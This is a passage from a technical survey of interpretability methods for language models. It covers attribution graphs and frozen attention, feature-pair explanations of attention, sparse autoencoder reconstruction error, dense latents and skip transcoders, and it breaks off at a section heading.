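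The local replacement model matches the original perfectly on this prompt even though the CLT did badly. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT did badly because the prompt was so unlike the text it was trained on. If so, the method is likely to be weakest on deliberately disguised prompts, which are among those safety researchers most want to understand. The problem isn't limited to odd spelling. Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs contain too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

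### What frozen attention hides

The replacement and completeness scores account for the error nodes but not for the frozen attention patterns. A graph shows what information a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position. Influence through the head still counts as fully explained.

The standard example is induction, in which a model continues a phrase by finding an earlier occurrence of it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". These edges show that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model picked that word over others in the text, such as "visiting" or "sad". The graph leaves out this more interesting step because the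 model picks the word that had followed "Aunt" through its attention pattern, which the graph takes as given.

The same problem is more serious with a multiple-choice question. When asked what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this mainly to a feature that marks the tokens following "(B)". It doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to fire on correct answers and showed that they played a crucial role. They acknowledge that in many such cases freezing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

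The omission can also be partial. When the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where the heads attend.

Neither score can detect this. For example, some small research models have only attention layers and no MLPs, so their attribution graphs have no error nodes and both scores equal 1 on every prompt. Such models can perform induction, but their graphs would explain "Sally" no better than Haiku's graph does. They would only connect input tokens to an output token, with all the computation hidden in the frozen weights.

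Frozen attention does less harm when the important steps happen at one position. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs to anticipate "accountant". The graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model contain an "accountant" feature at the last word that promotes "an", and disabling such features made "an" less likely. The graph still does not explain how the model gathered the information about financial records, but Hanna and Ameisen were not studying that.

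### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to explain the patterns that the original graphs had frozen. In a standard attention head, the weights come from scores of the form

score(t, s) = xₜᵀ M xₛ

where M is a fixed matrix, t is the position that is looking for information (the query) and s is a position it might take it from (the key). A function called softmax then turns the scores for all the available positions into weights that sum to 1.

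If an SAE splits each of the two activations into a sum of features, a constant and an error, multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of components. For example, if a "first name" feature has strength 2 at the query, a "title" feature has strength 3 at the key, and M gives the pair a weight of 0.5, that pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With a hundred active features on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head and two positions, so the analyst looks at the largest.

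The analyst also has to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is hard with transcoders because two features may be many layers apart, with many possible routes between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route has 13 options at each layer (any one of the heads, or none), so there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so they could calculate each head's share of it.

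Kamath and colleagues found two steps on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. First, some heads move information about "Aunt" onto the word "Sally". They attend to "Aunt" because "first name" features at the query match features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key. Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed only the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

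It also became clearer how the model answers the multiple-choice question. The heads that lead to "B" tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. But Kamath and colleagues could trace the computation of the "correct answer" features back only as far as features for 1945 and the end of the war. Beyond that, error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

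In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on the word "banana" contribute to both answers, but the differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ. Unexpectedly, the difference lies in which heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one only in the input to these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this, because it adds all the heads together.

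The method explains the scores but not the full attention pattern, because softmax makes each position's weight depend on the other positions' scores. A position with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.95 if its only rival scores 0, but 0.12 if the rival scores 5. To explain why a head attended to one word, the analyst may therefore need to explain why it ignored the others, which so far requires checking them by hand. Many models also change M according to the distance between the two positions, which the features don't capture. Any pair that includes an SAE error is as unreadable as before.

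The method of Kamath and colleagues explains more of the attention but leaves the MLPs opaque. It uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so the original MLPs do the computing between one layer's features and the next. The edges that pass through the MLPs are no longer exact and may hold only for the prompt in question.

### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach is to replace attention with an interpretable substitute, as transcoders do for MLPs, but this hasn't become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, describes circuit tracing as replacing the MLPs and keeping the model's own attention.

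One obstacle is that attention heads are not natural units. An April 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports significant evidence of attention superposition, in which several heads jointly move one kind of information. The update also describes tests of multi-token transcoders, whose features can draw on combinations of heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a replacement layer called Lorsa. It has thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. Some of them are cleaner versions of familiar types, such as induction heads.

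OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. According to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, from Neuronpedia, Neuronpedia users can now generate such attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa heads as a new type of node.

"Complete" means that every layer has a readable replacement, though the replacements can still miss things. A Lorsa head still has to compute where to attend, and a graph whose edges add up exactly still has to treat the result as fixed. The Transformer Circuits Thread update likewise identifies why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem. Replacement layers also introduce errors. Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs before settling on the residual stream. With both earlier methods, errors built up from layer to layer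 until error nodes dominated the graphs.

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes most of a model's attention weights exactly zero. In GPT-2, covering 90% of the attribution then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The remaining weights still need an explanation, and any explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original GPT-2.

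## What is in the part of the activations that autoencoders miss?

Error terms would be a temporary inconvenience if larger SAEs steadily got rid of them. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and found that the error does fall with size, but towards a floor above zero. For a dictionary of n features with k active at a time, they fitted the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k · log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

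where L is in effect the FVU. Only the part before the plus sign depends on the size of the dictionary. With 16 million features, 32 of them active, that part is about 0.10 and the floor is about 0.20. Ten times as many features would lower the total only from 0.30 to 0.27.

Gao and colleagues were not sure that there should be a floor. They guessed that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with pure noise as the extreme case. To test the effect of noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the error on this data fell roughly as n^−0.04, where n is the dictionary size, compared with n^−0.26 on GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. Noise mixed into the activations could produce a floor like the one in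 GPT-4, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

The missing variance, or dark matter, could also come from features too rare for the SAE to have learned, or from its errors on features it has learned. A bigger dictionary would help only with the features it hasn't learned.

### How predictable are the errors?

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested the regressions on the rest.

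One regression predicts the size of the error. It looks for a vector a that minimises

E(a·x − ‖ε‖²)²

where x is the activation and ε is the error. Engels and colleagues report that this probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in error size, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the length of the activation, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

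Another regression predicts the error vector itself. It looks for a matrix V that minimises

E‖Vx − ε‖²

This map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. V does more than restore length missing from the SAE reconstructions. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if V only corrected for that, Vx would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs are mostly failing to learn some large linear subspaces.

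Predicting the error with V does not explain it. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, V contains about 12.8 million numbers that nobody has interpreted. Adding Vx to the reconstruction would lower the FVU, much as the skip connection described at the start does, without making anything more readable.

The map is more useful for measuring what it cannot predict. Engels and colleagues define

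nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Vx)

which is the share of the activation's variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map accounts for. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and V predicts half of its error, the nonlinear FVU is about 0.15.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU hardly changed as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, but it fell when more features were active. On individual tokens too, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank in larger SAEs, while the rest stayed about the same size. Larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

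### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

For the layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the total error of SAEs with an L0 near 60 as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^−0.317

This gives an FVU of 0.31 with 16,000 features and 0.22 with a million. The limit of 0.186 is higher than the constant nonlinear FVU, so some linearly predictable error would apparently remain no matter how large the dictionary was. They therefore split the error into three components.

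| Component | Measurement | Suspected source |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | The part that disappears as the dictionary grows | Features too rare for the SAE to have learned |
| Linear error | The gap between the limit of the total error and the nonlinear FVU | Structure or noise spread over too many directions for a sparse sum |
| Nonlinear error | What remains after adding x̂ and Vx | Mistakes in the features the SAE has learned |

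In a simple model of the suspected sources of error, an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses the remainder and the rarer features. It also introduces its own errors, such as giving a feature a strength of 1.7 when the true strength is 2. If the missing features point in directions that the learned features don't use, a fixed linear map can pick them out of the activation. A linear map can't pick out errors that depend on which features the SAE switches on, because that switching is nonlinear.

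Engels and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial activations. They used an SAE's own reconstructions, since they knew exactly which features these contained. They removed some features from the dictionary, then added noise either to the activations, to imitate a dense remainder, or to the SAE's output, to imitate its mistakes. Their estimate of the dense remainder had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to its output. But the method failed when they built the activations from random vectors, because the supposedly constant nonlinear part changed with the number of missing features even without noise. The split can be trusted only if a model's true features are arranged much like those of an SAE.

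### Do the linear and nonlinear parts really differ?

Engels and colleagues then compared the part of the error that V predicts, including absent features, with the part it doesn't. They first tried to predict the size of each part from the activation, as they had done for the whole error. A vector that is a sum of perpendicular features should have a predictable size. Suppose that two such features have strengths of 3 and 2 whenever they are active, and let a = (3, 2). When both are active, x = (3, 2), and both a·x and ‖x‖² equal 13. When only the feature of strength 3 is active, both equal 9. Across 329 SAEs, the size of the nonlinear part was notably harder to predict, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features. This evidence is indirect because the prediction is exact only when each feature has one fixed strength, and real features vary.

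They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of one SAE's error, which were about equal in size. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, about 54% for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The gap would probably be wider if one part consisted largely of real features and the other contained hardly any.

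In the third comparison, Engels and colleagues added one part of the error at a time to the SAE's reconstruction and inserted the result into Gemma 2 9B. Each part recovered cross-entropy loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than that. The nonlinear part therefore matters to the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

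Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear part. First, they kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for the best few features for each activation. This cut the total FVU by 3–5% and left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error consists of mistakes by the SAE, the main mistake is evidently not in how the encoder chooses features.

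Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of SAEs attached to earlier components. These outputs predicted only 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error, depending on the component. The SAE's reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they caution that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

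### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions damage GPT-2 small much more than random vectors at the same distance from the true activation. This comparison depends heavily on how the random vectors are chosen. Gurnee's were equally likely to lie in any direction from the true activation, but real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The random vectors may therefore differ from the true activation mostly in directions that the model hardly uses.

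Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had tried more realistic steps, moving an activation towards another real activation or towards an artificial one with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that this baseline partly erases the original activation x as well as adding something new, because a step from x towards y has the direction y − x. The erasure alone might account for much of the damage, so they used the difference between two unrelated activations, y₁ − y₂, which doesn't involve x.

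With these steps, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. The two were nearly the same at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates the result. Lee and Heimersheim's results do undermine the idea that SAE errors are unusually destructive. In many cases an SAE's error does considerable harm, but only about as much as a step of the same length in a direction in which real activations vary.

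The harm from an SAE's errors also depends on what the SAE learned to preserve. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations. Moving GPT-2's activations a short distance in the direction of these SAEs' errors changed its output very little, but the effect rose sharply beyond a distance of about 50. (Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.) An end-to-end SAE can therefore have a large FVU and do relatively little damage.

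A part of the activations that holds little of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that isolated the part of a concept's vector most closely tied to the words the model might produce. This part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remaining 93–94% did so in 5%. The experiment did not test whether SAEs miss the important part, but it means that an SAE could have a small FVU and still miss something important.

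Even a complete set of features might not fully describe an activation. GPT-2's output normally stays almost constant when a real activation changes slightly. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), activations built from SAE features lacked this stability, even when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of the features in real activations. Features apparently combine in real activations with some structure that a list of features and their strengths does not capture.

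### Has the floor held up?

The evidence for a constant nonlinear error comes from the middle layers of two related models. Engels and colleagues had SAEs of several sizes for four other layers, where the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, but they had too few SAEs there to be sure of the trend. Llama Scope has only two dictionary sizes per layer, which is too few to show whether the nonlinear error stays constant.

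Later work supports the idea that much of the linear part consists of missing features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, note that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They reasoned that an SAE would miss less if it had fewer subjects to cover, so they trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and in Gemma 2 9B a linear map could predict less of the remaining error.

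The effect on nonlinear error is harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs and describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. But their formula defines nonlinear FVU as a share of the activation's variance, not of the remaining error, so a higher value would mean that the nonlinear error grew even as the total error shrank. On either reading, the result gives no sign that specialised training removes nonlinear error.

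Features with more than one dimension might explain why larger dictionaries help so slowly. For example, a model could represent a quantity as a position on a circle, and an SAE would need several features to cover the circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed that an SAE might keep spending new features on covering common shapes of this kind more finely instead of learning rarer concepts. In their model, the i-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a shape falls as m^−β when m features cover it. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that an SAE of size N discovers grows only as

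N^((1+β)/(1+α))

In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, the improvement stopped early and the SAEs did not waste features in this way.

Curved shapes could also produce the floor. A sum of k features lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions, so it leaves some error wherever the activations follow a curve. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They could estimate a floor for only six layers, because the others had SAEs in too few dictionary sizes. Within each model, the floor was higher in layers where the activations were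 more curved and had more local dimensions.

Curvature and dimension rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The SAEs reconstructed the flat shapes almost perfectly. Error caused by curvature would probably count as nonlinear in Engels and colleagues' split, although it would come from a mismatch between the model's representation and the SAE's design rather than from inaccurate estimates of feature strength.

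None of these studies shows that the floor is permanent. Zaher and colleagues note that the largest Gemma Scope SAEs had the least training for their size, so longer training might lower their error. The same objection applies to the limit of 0.186, which Engels and colleagues estimated from SAEs in the same collection. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that a constant in a fitted curve is not a proven minimum for every method.

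The size of the floor also depends on which variance is counted. Delisle and Tan found that when one direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU for the other directions is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, w was 0.70, so the correction factor is about 3.3. The factor may be smaller for Engels and colleagues' data, because they dropped the early tokens, where the extreme values that create such directions often occur. In the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active features left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

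If the missing structure is curved or depends on combinations of features, a different kind of dictionary might capture it. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder also responds to co-occurring features, so "coffee" and "star" can together contribute a direction for "Starbucks" that neither contributes alone. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead uses autoencoders that reconstruct the products of pairs of coordinates, so a feature can describe a curved surface. These decoders can fit more than a plain sum of directions can, so even if they lower the FVU, separate evidence would be needed that people can understand the added terms.

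## Are features that are active almost all the time explanations?

Engels and colleagues suspected that SAEs miss some structure because it is spread over too many directions for a sparse sum to capture. Some of this structure may still enter the dictionary through dense latents, which are features active on a large share of tokens, usually defined as more than 10%. "Latent" is another word for an SAE feature, and it is safer here because these features might not stand for any concept.

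### Why sparse training allows dense latents

Training limits how many latents are active at once, but not how often any particular latent is active. If fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, then

L0 = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …

For a dictionary of a given size, L0 depends only on the latents' average frequency, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out. A thousand latents that are each active on 0.1% of tokens add 1 to L0, and so does a single latent that is active on every token.

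A latent stays active if it reduces the error by more than the penalty for using it. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives this rule for JumpReLU, a common design that sets strengths below a threshold to zero. JumpReLU corresponds to minimising ½‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty of λ for each active latent. If no other latent covers the same direction, a latent of strength z lowers the first term by z²/2, so it is worth keeping when z is above √(2λ). With λ = 2, the threshold is 2, so if activations usually lie about 10 units from their average along some direction, a latent for that direction is worth keeping on nearly every token.

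Delisle and Tan found that 78% of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B lies along one line. One or two latents on that line could account for most of the variance explained while adding at most 1 to an L0 of 64. A latent that always takes the same value also adds as much to L0 as one whose value changes with every token, although scores based on description length distinguish between the two.

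SAEs tend to learn more dense latents as k, the limit on active latents, increases. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE could learn the k directions with the most variance, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small (768 dimensions) began to learn many dense latents at k = 256 and had far more at k = 512. At k = 512, enlarging the dictionary also affected the reconstruction error much less than it did at smaller k.

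### Two opposite latents make one coordinate

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Let u be a direction of length 1, and let t be the activation's coordinate along it. One latent has direction u and strength ReLU(t), while its partner has direction −u and strength ReLU(−t). Their combined contribution is

ReLU(t)·u + ReLU(−t)·(−u) = t·u

The pair therefore copies the activation exactly along one direction chosen by training, much as the coordinate dictionary described at the start copies each coordinate. At most one of the two features is active at a time, so the pair adds at most 1 to L0. Together the two features encode a single number, and splitting it by sign does not explain what it means.

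SAEs need two latents to represent a coordinate that can be positive or negative, because their latents' strengths cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues' design allows negative strengths by keeping the entries with the largest absolute values, and one of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also replaces each pair with one signed latent. This frees a place in the dictionary, but the remaining latent still carries the coordinate on almost every token. A copied coordinate can also be meaningful, as the "man" and "woman" example suggests, and it becomes an explanation when someone can interpret the direction, however many latents represent it.

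### Are the pairs a training failure?

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in a range of SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same every time. One, active on about 40% of tokens, was stronger later in the text. The other, active on about 35%, was stronger earlier in the text but did not activate on the first token. A latent for the first token was active on about 30% of tokens. Its activation on that token was nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8, and its much weaker activity elsewhere looked meaningless. A latent active on about 20% of tokens responded most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates.

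The latents for the first token and for repetition always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues guessed that the pairs were a symptom of failed optimisation, in which the denser latent sometimes fires when it shouldn't and its opposite cancels the mistake.

The two latents could cancel each other only if both were active on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner and that the two never fire together. That fits two latents splitting one coordinate, not a correction, although the pairs in GPT-2 small could be different.

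A theoretical result is also evidence against the guess. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the optimal dictionary for data that vary along a single line, with a penalty on the strengths of the latents. When the penalty is small, a quantity that is active less than half the time gets one latent, and a quantity that is active more often gets two opposite ones. Even a perfectly trained SAE would therefore produce pairs, at least in this simple case. The best constant to subtract is the median, so each member of a pair is active on at most half of the data, which agrees with the densities of 10% to 50% that researchers usually report.

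### Removing the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, made the most thorough study. They mainly used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer, and counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. To find opposite pairs, they gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

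where e is the set of weights a latent uses to read the activation and d is the direction it writes. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also appeared in a TopK SAE for GPT-2.

They then tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and zeroed the part of every activation that lay in the subspace spanned by its dense latents. A new SAE trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within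 about 100,000 steps, so longer training did not remove them.

This rules out the idea that SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the data. But it does not show that the model uses the dense directions, because a direction with large but useless variation would give the same result. Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

The two views are partly compatible. The dense signal comes from the activations, but the SAE splits it into opposite halves because it doesn't allow negative strengths. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs with different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. A dense latent may therefore mix several real signals, and its label may describe an arbitrary direction.

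### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes with automated tests. They chose the cut-offs by judgement and do not expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last full stop | Start of text: throughout; the others: mostly before layer 10 |
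| Context binding | Steering changes the topic as predicted in more than 75% of the cases where it changes | Middle layers |
| Entropy regulation ("nullspace") | More than 20% of the reading weights lie in directions that barely affect the output scores | Last layers |
| Letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Last layer |
| Part of speech ("meaningful word") | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
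| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Most layers |

Some of these latents have clear roles. One letter latent is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The role of the entropy class is less obvious. The matrix that turns the final activation into scores for possible next tokens maps some directions to almost zero. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, had already linked dense latents to these directions. A large value along one of them still increases the activation's overall size, so normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less certain. When Sun and colleagues ablated one such direction, the spread of the model's predictions (their entropy) changed substantially, but it changed much less when they froze the normalisation.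 Other latents in the class had almost no effect.

The context-binding latents don't seem to have a fixed meaning. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair marks whichever idea is currently active, though they could not rule out that it represents a general but obscure concept.

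Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. Even that may overstate how much is understood, because some of their classes describe a latent's direction, not its meaning. For example, 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 met the geometric test for the entropy class, including some that had little effect on entropy.

Dense features in transcoders may be easier to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, including ones for commas, line breaks and content words. The dense features did not form opposite pairs, and the two with the most complementary meanings had a similarity of only −0.14. A transcoder feature describes a step of computation, so there is less reason for it to be paired with a feature that covers the opposite direction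 of the same coordinate. Anthropic presents these results as informal.

### A latent can be real and explain little

Someone who knows a token's position can roughly predict how strongly a position latent will activate, but there is no comparable way to predict the principal-component latents. Sun and colleagues found that a pair of latents consistently reconstructed most of the direction of greatest variance, and that changing the SAE's size or L0 didn't remove the pair or add many more. Yet they generally could not interpret these latents. Calling the direction the first principal component describes how the activations are spread, but doesn't explain what the model represents there.

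The direction may still matter to the model. Delisle and Tan note that the extremely large values behind it help create attention sinks, tokens that heads attend to regardless of their content. An SAE has to preserve this signal for the model to work. The pair is then real and useful, and it improves the reconstruction score, but the analyst still has to interpret a number.

Such a latent can also mislead an analysis of other features. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) studied a principal-component latent that was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could find. A common test treats one feature as the "parent" of another, as "animal" is of "dog", if the first is active whenever the second is. The latent passed this test as the parent of many unrelated features.

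Looking for dense latents can miss this kind of copying. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on ten models, between 38 and 106 latents per model each covered part of the dominant direction. For three of the models, on tokens with extremely large values, these and other latents with some share of the direction took up about 63 of the 64 available places. A latent that is active mainly on such tokens may not be active often enough to count as dense.

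The dominant direction's contribution to the score also depends on how researchers preprocess the activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside that direction was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations, but only 1.03 times the total on the rescaled activations used in training.

### Penalising frequent latents

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, so the penalty is proportional to

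Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀)

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent active on 1% of tokens costs 0.011, barely more than before. One active on 50% costs 3.0 instead of 0.5.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and another common design. The SAEs evidently didn't need dense latents for most of their reconstruction.

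Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern in interpretability when they took a plain average of the scores over latents, but the new penalty tended to do better than the standard one when they weighted each latent by how often it was active. A plain average can hide copying. Suppose that 990 latents detect particular word pairs, each active on 0.1% of tokens with a score of 0.9, while 10 latents copy parts of the activation, each active on 50% of tokens with a score of 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. The weighted average is 0.23, which better describes the latents active on a typical token.

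Even so, Smith and colleagues were unsure that it was an improvement, because training might just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. Under the formula, replacing a latent active on 50% of tokens with ten that are each active on a different 5% lowers the penalty from 3.0 to 0.75, whether or not the ten mean anything. A reader of their post objected that if dense latents span a real dense subspace, splitting them would improve the SAE's scores while moving it further from the model's own features. The team agreed this was plausible.

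Delisle and Tan saw a related effect when they penalised the strength of latents instead of their frequency. In GPT-2, the copying became more reproducible, as the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred between training runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 and the error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. But more latents took part in the copying, with the number partly aligned with the dominant direction rising from 65 to 1,307.

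Sun and colleagues think their results challenge penalties of this kind. One of their suggestions is to design SAEs with capacity set aside for dense subspaces. This would at least separate the dense part from the sparse features, so researchers could measure it and try to interpret it separately.

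## What passes through a connection that skips the interpretable part?

A skip connection gives the dense part of a layer's computation a path of its own, so that it no longer has to take up places in the dictionary. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added such a path to a transcoder and called the result a skip transcoder:

f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂

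The first term is an ordinary transcoder, in which W₁ holds the weights applied to the input, TopK keeps the k strongest latents, and W₂ holds each latent's output direction. S is a full matrix that maps the layer's input directly to the output. Training starts with W₂ and S at zero and b₂ at the MLP's average output, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the squared error. TopK limits how many latents can be active, but nothing limits the use of S.

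### Why sparse latents need help

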